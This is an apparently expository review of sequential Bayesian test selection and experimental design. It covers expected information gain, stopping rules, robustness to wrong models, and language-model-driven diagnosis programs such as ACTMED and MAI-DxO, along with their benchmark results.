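COST-Q predicted as well as ordering both tests for everyone, at about four fifths of the cost. Learning only from men with complete records gave much worse predictions, partly because of the bias and partly because there were fewer records. With the threshold set to catch 90 percent of high-grade cancers, 59 percent of men without high-grade cancer would have avoided a biopsy under COST-Q, compared with 62 percent when everyone had both tests.

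The trial had measured everything in every man, so Zhou and colleagues deleted results with an invented rule that depended only on the risk score and earlier results. This rule guaranteed the condition that doctors act only on recorded findings. The experiment shows that the correction works when the condition is true, but real doctors' decisions may not satisfy it. An ordinary regression fitted to the undeleted data had a lower total loss than COST-Q, even though the regression used both tests for every man.

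## Planning several tests ahead, stopping, and wrong models, 2021 to 2026

COST-Q could work backwards from the last decision because it had only two tests to plan. When there are many tests, or the options form a continuous range, such as where to place a sensor, the tree of possible results is too large to search. Since 2021 several groups have computed approximate plans, mostly for experiments in general. These plans have mostly been tried in simulations. Some also decide when to stop. Nearly all of them assume that the model of the tests is correct.

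### Scoring a whole series at once

Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, trained a neural network as a policy that takes the past experiments and their results and returns the next experiment. The training target is the total information from the series, meaning the expected fall in entropy from the first prior to the last posterior. The entropies in between cancel, so the program doesn't need to compute them.

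A sequence of tests can gain a lot of information in total even when every early gain is small. In the example where each disease has two forms, suppose there are eight diseases and four tests are allowed. A policy that starts with the form test gains 0 bits from it and 1 bit from each of three digit tests, for a total of 3 bits. Greedy EIG orders four single-disease tests, which find the disease half the time and otherwise leave four candidates, for an expected total of 2 bits.

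To train the network, the program draws a true state from the prior, simulates a full series under the current policy and gives it the score

log( probability of the results given the true state / average probability of the results over all states )

For a single test, if DIME's predictor is exact, this score equals the drop in loss that DIME learns from, so the score's average is the test's EIG. When there are too many states to average over, the program uses the true state and a random sample of the others. This makes the score too low on average, by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows. The program then adjusts the network to raise the average score.

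In the main experiment, the policy had 30 measurements to locate two hidden signal sources. The table gives low and high estimates of the total information in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

| Method | Total information (nats) |
|---|---|
| Random measurements | 8.30 to 8.32 |
| One fixed plan | 8.84 to 8.91 |
| Greedy EIG, approximated | 8.78 to 9.06 |
| Deep Adaptive Design | 10.93 to 12.38 |

The trained network made all 30 choices in 0.05 seconds, while the greedy method, which recalculates the probabilities after every result, took 8,963 seconds. The network's time excludes training, which happens once, before the first experiment. The network's advantage in information was smaller on two other problems. With 20 questions about whether a person prefers money now or later, the network gained about 5.0 nats and a specialised greedy method about 4.5. With four counts of infected people in a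 simulated epidemic, the figures were 2.11 and 2.08, a difference within the margin of error.

Foster and colleagues point out that the network has two advantages in these comparisons. It plans ahead, and it avoids the errors that the greedy methods make when they approximate the posterior. To separate the two, they used a problem with one source on a line and two measurements, which is simple enough to calculate the greedy choice exactly. The greedy rule puts the first measurement at the centre of the prior. The network puts it a little to the left and then searches to the right, and it gains more information over the two measurements.

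The original method needed a formula for the probability of each result, and results that are independent once the true state is known. It also needed experiments that vary continuously, so it could not choose from a list of blood tests, although later versions can handle separate options.

### Budgets and limits on what can follow what

Planning matters more when one choice restricts the next. Loxley and Cheung show this with a ship searching for a submarine on a three-by-three grid. Each sonar search covers the ship's own square and the squares directly beside, above and below it. The ship can then move two squares along a row or column, or one square diagonally.

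The greedy rule starts in the centre, where the search covers five squares and has an EIG of 2.28 bits. The ship then has to search the four corners one at a time, so it may need four searches in total. The planned route starts in the middle of an edge, where the search covers only four squares and has an EIG of 1.88 bits. A search from the opposite edge then covers three more, and a third search removes any remaining uncertainty. After two searches, the planned route has gained 2.95 bits on average and the greedy route 2.64.

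On grids larger than six by six, a ship that maximises only the information gain from its next move can move out of reach of the unsearched squares. Every available move then scores the same, and the ship may never return. Loxley and Cheung address this with a method called rollout. For each possible next move, the program simulates the rest of the search under a simple short-sighted rule, then makes the move with the highest simulated total gain. On a seven-by-seven grid, this guarantees finding the submarine within 23 searches.

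A policy trained in advance is fast, but it can do badly if the budget or the permitted moves change after training. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a trained policy with planning during the experiment. The method, COPEx, builds a small tree that alternates between possible experiments and simulated results. It optimises all the choices in the tree together, keeping each within the limits, then carries out only the first, observes the real result and plans again. Two networks trained beforehand keep the computation manageable. One estimates the posterior after any set of results, and the other proposes good starting points for the search.

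One experiment estimated a person's preferences by asking them to compare pairs of baskets of goods. Abrupt changes between questions can confuse people, so the budget limited the total change from each pair to the next. The information gained before the budget ran out was as follows:

| Method | Budget of 100 (nats) | Budget of 150 (nats) | Computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPEx with no lookahead (greedy EIG) | 5.26 | 6.12 | 10 |
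| COPEx, one step ahead | 7.03 | 7.47 | 19 |
| COPEx, three steps ahead | 6.36 | 6.94 | 29 |
| Best policy trained in advance | 4.93 | 5.70 | under 0.1 |

Looking one step ahead gained 34 percent more information than the greedy rule on the smaller budget and 22 percent more on the larger, for about twice the computing time. Looking three steps ahead did no better than looking one step ahead, and possibly worse. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because small errors in the estimated posterior build up along deeper branches. In a version of the source-finding problem where each measurement had to be close to the last, the gain from looking ahead grew up to two or three steps and then levelled off, while computing time grew exponentially with depth.

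Guo and colleagues also tried their planner on problems where some measurements cost more than others. When the budget covered about ten measurements, lookahead clearly helped. When it covered about 20, the greedy rule did equally well, because the budget affected only the last few choices. A medical work-up limited to a few expensive tests is closer to the first case. However, COPEx is best suited to continuous choices, and a doctor with a short list of tests can often compare whole policies exactly.

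### Stopping as a decision

Deep Adaptive Design fixes the number of experiments in advance, and COPEx stops when the budget runs out. Neither compares running another experiment with stopping. Donald Berry and his co-authors had earlier designed a drug trial that made this kind of choice, using Bayesian calculations to decide whether to abandon the drug, continue looking for the right dose or move to a confirmatory trial. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (Cheng and Huan, 2025) treats the problem generally. The experimenter receives a reward for information, minus a charge for each experiment in the same unit, and chooses both the next experiment and when to stop.

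The reward can take two forms. In the terminal form, the experimenter receives one reward at the end, equal to the KL divergence from the first prior to the final posterior, minus the total cost of the experiments. In the incremental form, the experimenter receives a reward after each experiment, equal to the KL divergence from the beliefs before it to the beliefs after it, minus that experiment's cost.

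The incremental and terminal rewards can differ greatly for a single patient. Suppose A is positive and the doctor then orders the biopsy. The probability of disease rises from 0.20 to 0.50, then moves to 0.95 or 0.05 with equal chances. Before charges, the incremental reward is 0.322 + 0.714 = 1.036 bits whether the biopsy is positive or negative. The terminal reward is 1.936 bits if the biopsy is positive and 0.136 bits if it is negative, which also averages 1.036 bits.

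This holds in general. Split the logarithm in the terminal KL divergence into the change made by the latest experiment and the change made before it. In the second part only the newest posterior depends on the latest result, and coherent posteriors average to the beliefs held before it. So, on average,

KL(start to new beliefs) = KL(start to current beliefs) + KL(current to new beliefs)

Cheng and Huan apply this one experiment at a time, from the last to the first, and show that the totals agree even when the results determine when the experimenter stops. A program can therefore learn from a reward after every experiment, which is easier than learning from one reward at the end.

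They also prove that, for a given way of choosing experiments, it is best to stop when the reward for stopping now is at least as large as the expected reward for doing the next experiment and making the best stopping decisions after that. This follows the same logic as working backwards through the tree for A and the biopsy, with information in place of treatment outcomes.

Using a cut-off on the next test's score to decide when to stop can give a different answer from planning several tests ahead. In the example with eight diseases, suppose each test carries a charge of 0.6 bits. The best single test has an EIG of 0.544 bits, so a doctor who stops when no test is worth its charge would order nothing. But the form test and three digit tests together provide 3 bits for a charge of 2.4, a net gain of 0.6 bits. With a cut-off equal to the charge, the doctor may stop too soon but never too late,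 because if any one test is expected to yield more than its charge, doing that test and then stopping is better than stopping now.

Stopping at a fixed certainty can lead to too many tests or too few. Suppose a doctor tests until entropy falls below 0.30 bits. A patient with a 0.20 probability of disease, for whom only questionnaire C remains, would get the questionnaire at any price, although its EIG is only 0.019 bits. A patient at 0.05 would get no further tests, although the biopsy would still have an EIG of 0.167 bits and might be worth its price.

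Cheng and Huan first tested their method where the exact answer is known. The aim is to estimate one number from up to four noisy measurements, and the table gives the expected information in nats minus the charges:

| Charge per measurement | Stop after 1 | Stop after 2 | Stop after 3 | Stop after 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 2.55 | 2.75 | 2.89 |
| 0.25 | 1.95 | 2.05 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| 0.50 | 1.70 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 0.89 |

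In this problem the uncertainty falls by the same amount whatever the results, so the best stopping point can be fixed in advance. The trained policies came close to the right answers. With a charge of 0.25, neighbouring stopping points have such similar values that small training errors changed where the policies stopped.

The hardest test was a moving sensor that had to find the source of a spreading contaminant in at most four measurements. Early stopping could reinforce itself during training. An untrained policy moves the sensor badly, so its measurements provide little information and the estimated value of continuing is low. The program then starts to stop early and gets no training data on third or fourth measurements. Cheng and Huan corrected this by forcing long series of measurements at the start of training and gradually letting the stopping rule take over. With a charge of 0.5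 per measurement, the corrected policy made slightly more than three measurements on average and earned a much higher reward than the uncorrected one, which made about 2.4. In one simulated case, the uncorrected policy stopped after two measurements with a net reward of −0.56, while the corrected one made a third and earned 2.20. With a charge of 0.8, the two policies earned about the same.

The charge must be in the same unit as the information, so the method still requires a price per bit. Cheng and Huan note that the framework allows other rewards, and decision value is the natural choice for a doctor who knows the stakes of treatment.

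### When the model of the tests is wrong

EIG uses the model to calculate both the probabilities of the results and the change in beliefs, so the score gives no sign if the model is wrong. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) observe in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* that the experimenter relies on the model twice, to choose the experiment and to interpret it.

Suppose a doctor repeats blood test A after a positive result and treats the two results as independent. The first positive raises the probability of disease from 0.20 to 0.50, and the second raises it to 0.80, above the treatment threshold of 0.60. But the second result might just copy the first, for example because another substance in the patient's blood triggers the test every time. In that case the second positive adds no information, and the correct probability is still 0.50.

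The rules for choosing tests make this worse. After the first positive, the model gives a second A an EIG of 0.278 bits, or 0.0139 bits per dollar, compared with 0.0018 for the biopsy. Gain per cost therefore selects the useless repeat over the biopsy, which could settle the diagnosis. The model also predicts that treating patients who test positive twice will gain 320 per person who enters testing, before subtracting the price of the tests. In reality, 160 ill and 160 healthy people in every 1,000 test positive twice, and treating them all loses 320 per person who enters testing. More repeats add more false certainty, and after four positives the model puts the probability of illness at 0.985.

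A weaker dependence can also matter. If the second result copies the first with probability c and is otherwise independent, two positives bring the probability of disease to exactly 0.60 when c is one half, and the doctor should treat only if c is smaller. Records of repeated tests can reveal a false assumption of independence, but the EIG cannot. Half of the patients with a positive A would test negative the second time if the errors were independent, but none would if the second result were always a copy.

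*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) calls a model misspecified if no parameter values let it reproduce the true outputs. The model that treats repeat results as independent is misspecified in this sense, because no sensitivity below 1 would make independent results agree every time.

A wrong model can also lead the experimenter to collect data that don't reveal the error. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) study this in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, using models that fit a curve to measurements. Suppose the response to a dose between 0 and 1 is the square of the dose, but the model assumes a straight line. For a straight line, EIG is highest at the ends of the range, so the experimenter measures only at doses 0 and 1. The fitted line passes through both points but is too high everywhere in between.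 Its average squared error over the range is 1/30, six times that of the best straight line, which the experimenter would find by spreading the doses evenly. In models of this kind, the measurements with the highest EIG are the same whatever the results are, so collecting more data this way never reveals the curve.

In simulations, Sloman and colleagues found that this bias appeared when the model was too simple, but not when it was correct or more flexible than necessary. The bias grew as the model got further from the truth, and assuming more random noise in the measurements reduced the bias. The same pattern held in a simulated experiment on people's preferences, where the choice of questions does depend on earlier answers.

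### Designs that allow for error, and what they cost

Barlas and colleagues give less weight to results that look unreliable, both when updating beliefs and when scoring experiments. They tested this on a search for two hidden signal sources. With clean data, their method and ordinary EIG both found the sources. When some measurements were corrupted, ordinary EIG explored poorly and failed to find both sources, while the new method succeeded. Their method is designed for outliers and wrong assumptions about noise, not for duplicate results.

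Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, prepare for the worst case instead. They describe the choice of experiment as a game against an imaginary opponent, who may change the probabilities in the model to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. A limit on the KL divergence from the original model restricts how much the opponent can change. The experimenter picks the experiment that does best against this opponent. The limit corresponds to a trust level α between 0 and 1, where 1 means full trust in the model. The best response to the opponent is to update beliefs more cautiously than Bayes' rule does:

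posterior is proportional to prior × (probability of the result given the diagnosis)^α

The score that replaces EIG, for a test with separate results, is

robust gain = α / (α − 1) × log₂ Σ [ Σ p(d) × p(r|d)^α ]^(1/α)

where the outer sum runs over results and the inner one over diagnoses. As α approaches 1 the score becomes the ordinary EIG, and as α approaches 0 it falls to zero for every experiment. For values near 1, it is roughly EIG minus a penalty for tests whose information varies a lot from one case to another.

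With α at 0.5 and a prior of 0.20, blood test A scores 0.095 bits instead of 0.182, and the biopsy scores 0.287 instead of 0.492. The biopsy still scores higher, but the doctor can count on a little over half the information that the ordinary model predicts.

The cautious update would also have prevented the mistake with the repeated test. A positive A normally multiplies the odds of disease by 4, but with α at 0.5 it multiplies them by 2. Two positives then raise the probability from 0.20 to 0.50, which is correct if the second is a copy of the first. But a third copy would raise it to 0.67, above the treatment threshold, so a fixed discount only delays the error. If the repeats are independent, patients with two positives have a true probability of 0.80, and the discount leaves them untreated when treatment would have gained them 2,000 each on average.

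Abdulsamad and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated experiments on each of two problems where the model assumed noise that was too mild. In the first, which fitted a straight line, choosing the experiment with α at 0.056 instead of 1 reduced the typical error of the estimates by 4 percent, from 0.257 to 0.247. In the second, which compared two versions of something, such as two web page designs, on a group of people, an α of 0.115 reduced the error by a third, from 0.106 to 0.071. Lowering α further to 0.056, which means trusting the model even less, raised the error slightly. Ordinary Bayesian updating was badly overconfident in both problems, with stated ranges that contained the truth much less often than they should have. Lower values of α largely corrected this.

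The experiments show one drawback of the robust score. In the comparison of two versions with 100 people, full trust in the model put 41 of them in one group. At an α of 0.147 or below, the robust score put nobody in that group, so the experiment gave no data on one of the two versions. The average error was still lower than with full trust, except at the lowest α tried, 0.011, where it was higher.

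Abdulsamad and colleagues acknowledge that preparing for the worst case can be too conservative, and that the experimenter has to choose α by judgement before seeing any data. How to adjust α as results arrive is an open question. The method chooses one experiment at a time, so it does not yet protect a policy that plans several tests ahead.

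## Language models as the source of the probabilities, 2025 and 2026

In the work described so far, the probabilities of test results came from a published table, a formula or a network fitted to patients' records. Since 2025 several programs have taken them from a large language model, a network trained on a great deal of text, including medical text. A hospital then doesn't need its own records or a model trained for each disease. But a language model estimates each probability separately, so its estimates may be inconsistent with one another, and the formulas for EIG assume that they are consistent.

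### How ACTMED chooses a test

Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, built a program called ACTMED that takes every probability in the calculation from a language model. It writes what the doctor knows about the patient as a short text and then repeats these steps:

1. The language model reads the text and returns the probability that the patient has the disease, as a single number. This is the prior.
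2. For each test not yet done, the model invents ten plausible results.
3. ACTMED adds each invented result to the text in turn, and the model returns a new probability.
4. ACTMED calculates the KL divergence from the prior to each of the ten new probabilities, averages the ten, and divides by the logarithm of the test's cost.
5. The doctor orders the test with the highest score, or overrules the program. The real result goes into the text and the next round begins.

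When there are ten blood tests to choose from, ACTMED needs 100 invented results and 100 probabilities for the first round. Scoring one test took about 20 seconds, although a hospital could run the requests at the same time. ACTMED considers one disease at a time, as a yes-or-no question. A doctor weighing several competing diagnoses would run it once for each, and the resulting probabilities might not add up to 1.

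The stopping rule starts from δ, the distance between the current probability and 0.5, where ACTMED switches its diagnosis. It sets a target probability of 0.5 ± γ × δ, where the user chooses γ between 0 and 1. The program orders a test only if its expected KL divergence is at least as large as the divergence of a move straight to the target. The price of the test plays no part. The formula leaves the sign open, and the description in words, where γ is the share of the distance to 0.5 that a test must cover, implies a different target. For a patient at 0.20, δ is 0.30 and the three readings are:

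| Where the target lies | Target and required gain, γ = 0.3 | Target and required gain, γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Short of 0.5, by γ × δ | 0.41, 0.165 bits | 0.29, 0.033 bits |
| Past 0.5, by γ × δ | 0.59, 0.525 bits | 0.71, 0.873 bits |
| Above 0.20, by γ × δ | 0.29, 0.033 bits | 0.41, 0.165 bits |

In the experiments, a higher γ led to fewer tests, which rules out the first reading. Under the second reading, the rule would be almost useless if the beliefs were coherent. The biopsy, with an expected gain of 0.492 bits, would fail when γ is 0.3. When γ is 0.7, even a perfect test would fail, because its expected gain cannot exceed the prior entropy of 0.722 bits. The third reading fits the results and requires gains that real tests can provide, but it contradicts the printed formula.

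Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues add that once the program stops, no further result would alter the prediction. That does not follow, because the rule uses only the average gain over possible results. For a patient with a probability of 0.10, with γ at 0.5 and the third reading, the required gain is 0.222 bits. Test S, which is rarely positive but very specific, has an EIG of 0.112, so the program stops, although S would be positive in about 5 percent of such patients and raise their probability to 0.82.

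### Accuracy, tests saved and a review by clinicians

ACTMED ran on two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The patients came from three public datasets: 157 people, some with chronic kidney disease; 112 people, half with hepatitis C; and 768 women, some with diabetes. A fourth dataset had 110 teaching cases on many diseases, each paired with an invented case whose laboratory values pointed away from the diagnosis.

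Each method could order three tests per patient. In one comparison the language model named three tests for everyone before seeing any patient, and in another it simply picked the next test itself, without any calculation. A third method picked at random, and a fourth received every result. The percentages of correct diagnoses with GPT-4o were:

| Method | Kidney disease | Hepatitis C | Diabetes | Teaching cases |
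|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTMED | 99.9 | 83.9 | 66.8 | 74.6 |
| Same three tests for everyone | 99.9 | 75.7 | 54.8 | 72.3 |
| Model picks the next test | 99.9 | 72.9 | 55.0 | 68.1 |
| Random tests | 99.5 | 65.7 | 58.1 | 64.0 |
| All tests | 100 | 80.7 | 59.2 | 71.9 |

The kidney records don't show which method is better, because even randomly chosen tests were nearly always enough. On hepatitis, ACTMED beat the other ways of choosing three tests by at least eight points, or about nine patients. It also did better there than using the full set of results, and it ranked ill patients above healthy ones more reliably.

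The diabetes result is weaker than it looks. The published figures imply that about 65 percent of these women did not have diabetes, so always answering "no diabetes" would have been right about that often. ACTMED was right 66.8 percent of the time with GPT-4o and 56.9 percent with GPT-4o-mini. Both models overestimated the risk, and GPT-4o-mini gave women without diabetes an average probability of 0.716. More results raised its estimates further, so a method that ordered fewer tests made fewer false alarms. The chance that a random woman with diabetes got a higher risk estimate than a random woman without it, which does not depend on the cut-off, was 0.803 for ACTMED with GPT-4o and 0.815 when the model had every result. ACTMED's three tests therefore ranked the patients about as well as the full set did.

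In the experiment, calculating a score from the language model's estimates worked better than letting the same model pick tests directly. The experiment does not show whether the model's probabilities are better than ones fitted to patients' records, because it included no comparison method that, like DIME, learns from such records.

With the stopping rule switched on and γ at 0.7, GPT-4o ordered an average of 2.27 tests for hepatitis, 1.69 for diabetes and 1.04 for kidney disease, instead of three. This is about 45 percent fewer tests on average across the three sets. Accuracy hardly changed, except on hepatitis, where it fell from 83.9 to 81.6 percent. The reduction doesn't measure money saved, because every test in every experiment was given the same cost. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues explain that realistic prices would have needed expert advice. The experiments therefore tested choosing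 tests by EIG and deciding when to stop, but not dividing by cost.

Three clinicians and two senior medical students then reviewed 30 simulated work-ups, each with three decisions. They rated the decision reasonable in 94.5 percent of their 450 individual verdicts. They saw no work-ups from another method, so the review does not show whether ACTMED's choices were better than the alternatives, and a reasonable test may still not be worth its cost. The reviewers also mentioned cases where practice departs from the calculation, such as a protocol that requires one particular test for Covid-19 whatever its score.

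The program depends heavily on the language model it uses. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the ten generated results were often identical, so they showed no uncertainty. Accuracy on hepatitis was 69.9 percent, compared with 79.3 percent when the model received all the test results. A smaller medical model generated impossible values, such as a fractional number of pregnancies.

### The claim that entropy favours useless tests

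Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues chose KL divergence because they believe that the other form of EIG, the expected fall in entropy, can rank a useless test above an informative one. In their example, a patient's probability of disease is 0.10. A useless test leaves it there, while an informative test might raise it to 0.60, where entropy is higher, so they argue that the useless test would score higher on expected fall in entropy.

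The example leaves out the informative test's other result. For coherent beliefs, the posteriors have to average 0.10. If the test raises the probability to 0.60 in 15 percent of patients, it must lower it to about 0.012 in the rest, since 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.012 = 0.10. The two calculations are then:

| Result | Chance | Posterior | Fall in entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
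| Positive | 0.15 | 0.600 | −0.502 | 1.083 |
| Negative | 0.85 | 0.012 | 0.377 | 0.097 |
| Average | | | 0.245 | 0.245 |

The useless test scores zero on both measures. Entropy would be misleading only if every result raised the probability to 0.60, but in that case the doctor should have started at 0.60.

Even so, KL divergence did better in the experiments. On hepatitis with GPT-4o, choosing tests by KL divergence gave 83.9 percent correct, compared with 77.0 percent for entropy. With GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 82.5 and 77.0 percent. The differences were one or two points on diabetes and two or less on kidney disease. Since the two formulas agree whenever beliefs are coherent, the gap must come from incoherent estimates, the small number of simulated results, or chance.

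The effect of incoherence can be worked out exactly. Let p be the prior and m the average of the simulated posteriors, and define the spread as the entropy of m minus the average entropy of the posteriors. Then

entropy score = spread + H(p) − H(m)

KL score = spread + KL divergence from p to m

If m equals p, the extra terms vanish and both scores equal the spread, which is the EIG. If p is 0.10 but the posteriors average 0.15, the entropy score is 0.141 bits too low and the KL score only 0.018 bits too high. For small drifts, the KL error grows with the square of the drift, while the entropy error grows in proportion to it unless the prior is close to 0.50. KL divergence is therefore the safer formula for slightly incoherent estimates, although not for the reason given in the paper.

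If a model's beliefs are coherent, its average probability over a large group of patients stays the same however many tests they have. The language models' averages drifted. GPT-4o-mini's average probability of diabetes was 0.606 after one test, 0.696 after three and 0.768 after all of them. GPT-4o's average for hepatitis rose from 0.209 to 0.326. Most hepatitis estimates were below 0.50, where an upward drift lowers the entropy score, which may be why KL divergence gained most on that set.

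KL divergence has its own fault, because it counts drift, the gap between the prior and the average posterior, as information. A worked example by Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues has a patient with a 0.20 probability of kidney disease. A high creatinine result raises it to 0.65, and a normal one also raises it, to 0.22. This is incoherent, because the posteriors, weighted by how likely each result is, should average to the prior. If the published score of 0.134 uses natural logarithms, it would require a high result in 28 percent of patients. The posteriors would then average 0.34, and about 40 percent of the score would be drift. The drift can be removed by measuring each posterior from the average of the simulated posteriors instead of from the separately estimated prior, as the simulation method from 2023 does. The score then measures only how far the posteriors spread around their average.

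### Scores that come from noise

Random error remains after drift is removed. Suppose a test is useless, but the language model's estimate after each invented result is either 0.10 or 0.30 when it should be 0.20. The posteriors average 0.20, so the beliefs look coherent, but both formulas give the test an EIG of 0.047 bits, higher than the 0.019 bits for Questionnaire C, which does carry information. KL divergence is never negative, so errors in the estimates cannot cancel out in the KL score the way they might in an ordinary average.

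Noise in the probabilities matters most when the remaining tests would add little information. In a hepatitis case from the ACTMED experiments, the best test in the first round, a liver enzyme test, scored 0.316. In the second round every remaining test scored 0.028 or less, and in the third every score was between 0.012 and 0.020. Random variation of 0.10 around a probability of 0.20 would produce scores of about 0.03 in natural logarithms, so the order of the later tests may have been largely random.

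The instructions for inventing results introduce a different error. ACTMED's prompts ask for edge cases and outliers as well as typical values, and tell the model to assume that the patient may or may not have the disease. This prevents ten identical answers but can make rare results too common. Test S is positive in 8.8 percent of patients with a prior of 0.20. If half of its invented results were positive, its KL score would rise from 0.171 to 0.862 bits, well above the biopsy's true score of 0.492 bits. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues found that the invented and real results had similar distributions across each group of patients, but this does not show that the probabilities are right for an individual patient.

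Asking a language model the same question repeatedly shows how noisy its probabilities are. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) gives a model a fixed list of diagnoses, including "other", and requires probabilities that add up to 1. It then measures how much the answer changes when the question is repeated, when the diagnoses are reordered, when the wording changes and when the list itself changes. A test's score is no reason to order the test if such repeats alone produce a larger score. Newer models still have this problem. In *Output Discipline Sets the Floor*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a traditional Chinese medicine task and found that repeated runs differed by up to 0.39 of the score range, even for some of the strongest models.

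A program can avoid incoherence by asking the language model for different numbers. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) sets out the standard form of the method, which uses a prior over the possible truths and a probability for each result given each truth. If the model supplies those numbers once and the program applies Bayes' rule, the posteriors average to the prior automatically. For blood test A, the program asks for the prior, the sensitivity and the specificity, and calculates the rest. The EIG is still wrong if the model gives the wrong sensitivity.

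There is some evidence that language models' probabilities can change sensibly in response to real results. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) tracks the probability of each disease after every step in 546 hospital admissions with 12 diseases. The correct disease ranked first in 71.4 percent of runs on the history alone and in 93.3 percent after the work-up, and its average probability rose from 0.68 to 0.91. If beliefs are well calibrated, the average probability of the correct disease cannot exceed the share of cases in which it ranks first, as is the case here both before and after the work-up. For 10 of the 12 diseases, the largest average increase followed a test that guidelines use to make the diagnosis. These findings concern beliefs after real results, but EIG also needs the right beliefs about results that have not arrived.

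ACTMED's published pseudocode also differs from the formula in its text. The formula measures the divergence of the posterior from the prior, as EIG requires, but the pseudocode measures the divergence of the prior from the posterior. This reversed score is 0.202 bits for blood test A and 0.732 for the biopsy. It is infinite for test R, whose negative result excludes the disease, so any test that could rule out a disease with certainty would rank first regardless of its other merits. The pseudocode draws a new prior for every simulated result, which adds noise, although an appendix describes the prior as constant. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, their results are not evidence about EIG.

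### The logarithm of the cost

ACTMED divides by the logarithm of a test's cost, which may include money, invasiveness and delay. Taking the logarithm shrinks the difference between cheap and expensive tests, but it also makes the ranking depend on the unit of cost. The scores for the three tests from earlier sections, at a prior of 0.20, are:

| Unit of cost | Questionnaire C, 1 dollar | Blood test A, 20 dollars | Biopsy B, 400 dollars | First choice |
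|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cents | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.046 | Biopsy |
| Dollars | Undefined | 0.061 | 0.082 | Biopsy |
| Tens of dollars | −0.008 | 0.263 | 0.133 | Blood test A |

The logarithm of 1 is zero, so dividing by the logarithm of the cost gives an undefined score for a one-dollar test. If costs are measured in tens of dollars, C costs 0.1, whose logarithm is negative, so a useful, cheap test scores below a useless one. Changing the base of the logarithm doesn't solve either problem, because it multiplies every score by the same factor.

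The unit used for prices effectively determines how much cost affects the ranking. As the unit gets smaller, the logarithms of the prices become proportionally closer, and the ranking approaches that of plain EIG. As the unit approaches the price of the cheapest test, that test's score grows without limit. Adding 1 to each price before taking the logarithm would prevent the division by zero, but the ranking would still depend on the unit, as it does in Núñez's EG2 formula.

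At real prices, taking the logarithm of cost can make the penalty for expensive tests weak. *SCOPE-AD* (2026) compares programs for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, including ACTMED, on records from 2,218 people. Its seven groups of tests range from cognitive scales, at 50 dollars, to a brain scan that shows amyloid or tau, the proteins that build up in the disease, at 2,975 dollars. The scan costs about 60 times as much as the scales, so under the plain ratio it would need to provide about 60 times as much information to rank above them. With logarithms of dollars it needs only about twice as much. The formula doesn't account for the stakes of the decision, though high stakes might justify such a weak penalty. The penalty also depends on the unit of price, so a user who entered prices in hundreds of dollars would change it unintentionally.

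### The cost of a whole work-up

A score for a single test does not show what a patient's whole work-up will cost, because a cheap first test may lead to an expensive second one. A more direct check is to have a program diagnose each patient from beginning to end, then add up the bill and count the correct diagnoses, as Turney did for decision trees.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, did this at Microsoft with 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. Each case in their benchmark, SDBench, begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or program can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file responds, revealing a finding only when asked for it. If the file has no result for a requested test, the model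 makes up one consistent with the case. In earlier trials the response was "not available", so the doctor or program could infer that they were on the wrong track.

Another language model grades the final diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a score of four or more counts as correct because treatment would be much the same as for the true diagnosis. Each visit costs 300 dollars, regardless of the number of questions. Test prices are those a large American health system listed in 2023.

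Nori and colleagues also built MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities, and the second proposes up to three tests that would best separate them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth looks for cheaper alternatives and vetoes expensive tests of little use, and the fifth checks for errors. After debating, the panel agrees to ask a question, order a set of tests or give a diagnosis. It weighs information against cost in words, without computing EIG.

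| Diagnostician | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| OpenAI's o3, plain prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The comparison with physicians overstates the programs' advantage in ordinary medicine. The 21 physicians were generalists who could not search the internet, consult colleagues or refer a patient to a specialist, and the cases were published because they are unusual. The physicians also saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the programs' figures cover all 304. This difference does not favour the programs, because they did better on those 56 than on the full set.

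Comparing the two ways of using o3 is more informative, because the model and the cases are the same. The panel with a budget was slightly more accurate than o3 alone at less than a third of the cost. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 alone suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of 3,431 dollars. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser and then confirmed it with a blood test, at a cost of 795 dollars. The question was far cheaper than the scan and yielded more information, so a rule based on gain per cost should favour it.

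Removing the budget raised accuracy by two percentage points, or about six of the 304 cases, and raised the average bill by 2,339 dollars, which is about 117,000 dollars for each additional correct diagnosis. Whether that is worth paying depends on what a correct diagnosis would change for the patient, which SDBench does not measure. Every patient in SDBench is seriously ill, so Nori and colleagues note that they could not measure how often MAI-DxO would wrongly diagnose a disease in a healthy person. Their costs also leave out risk, discomfort and waiting.

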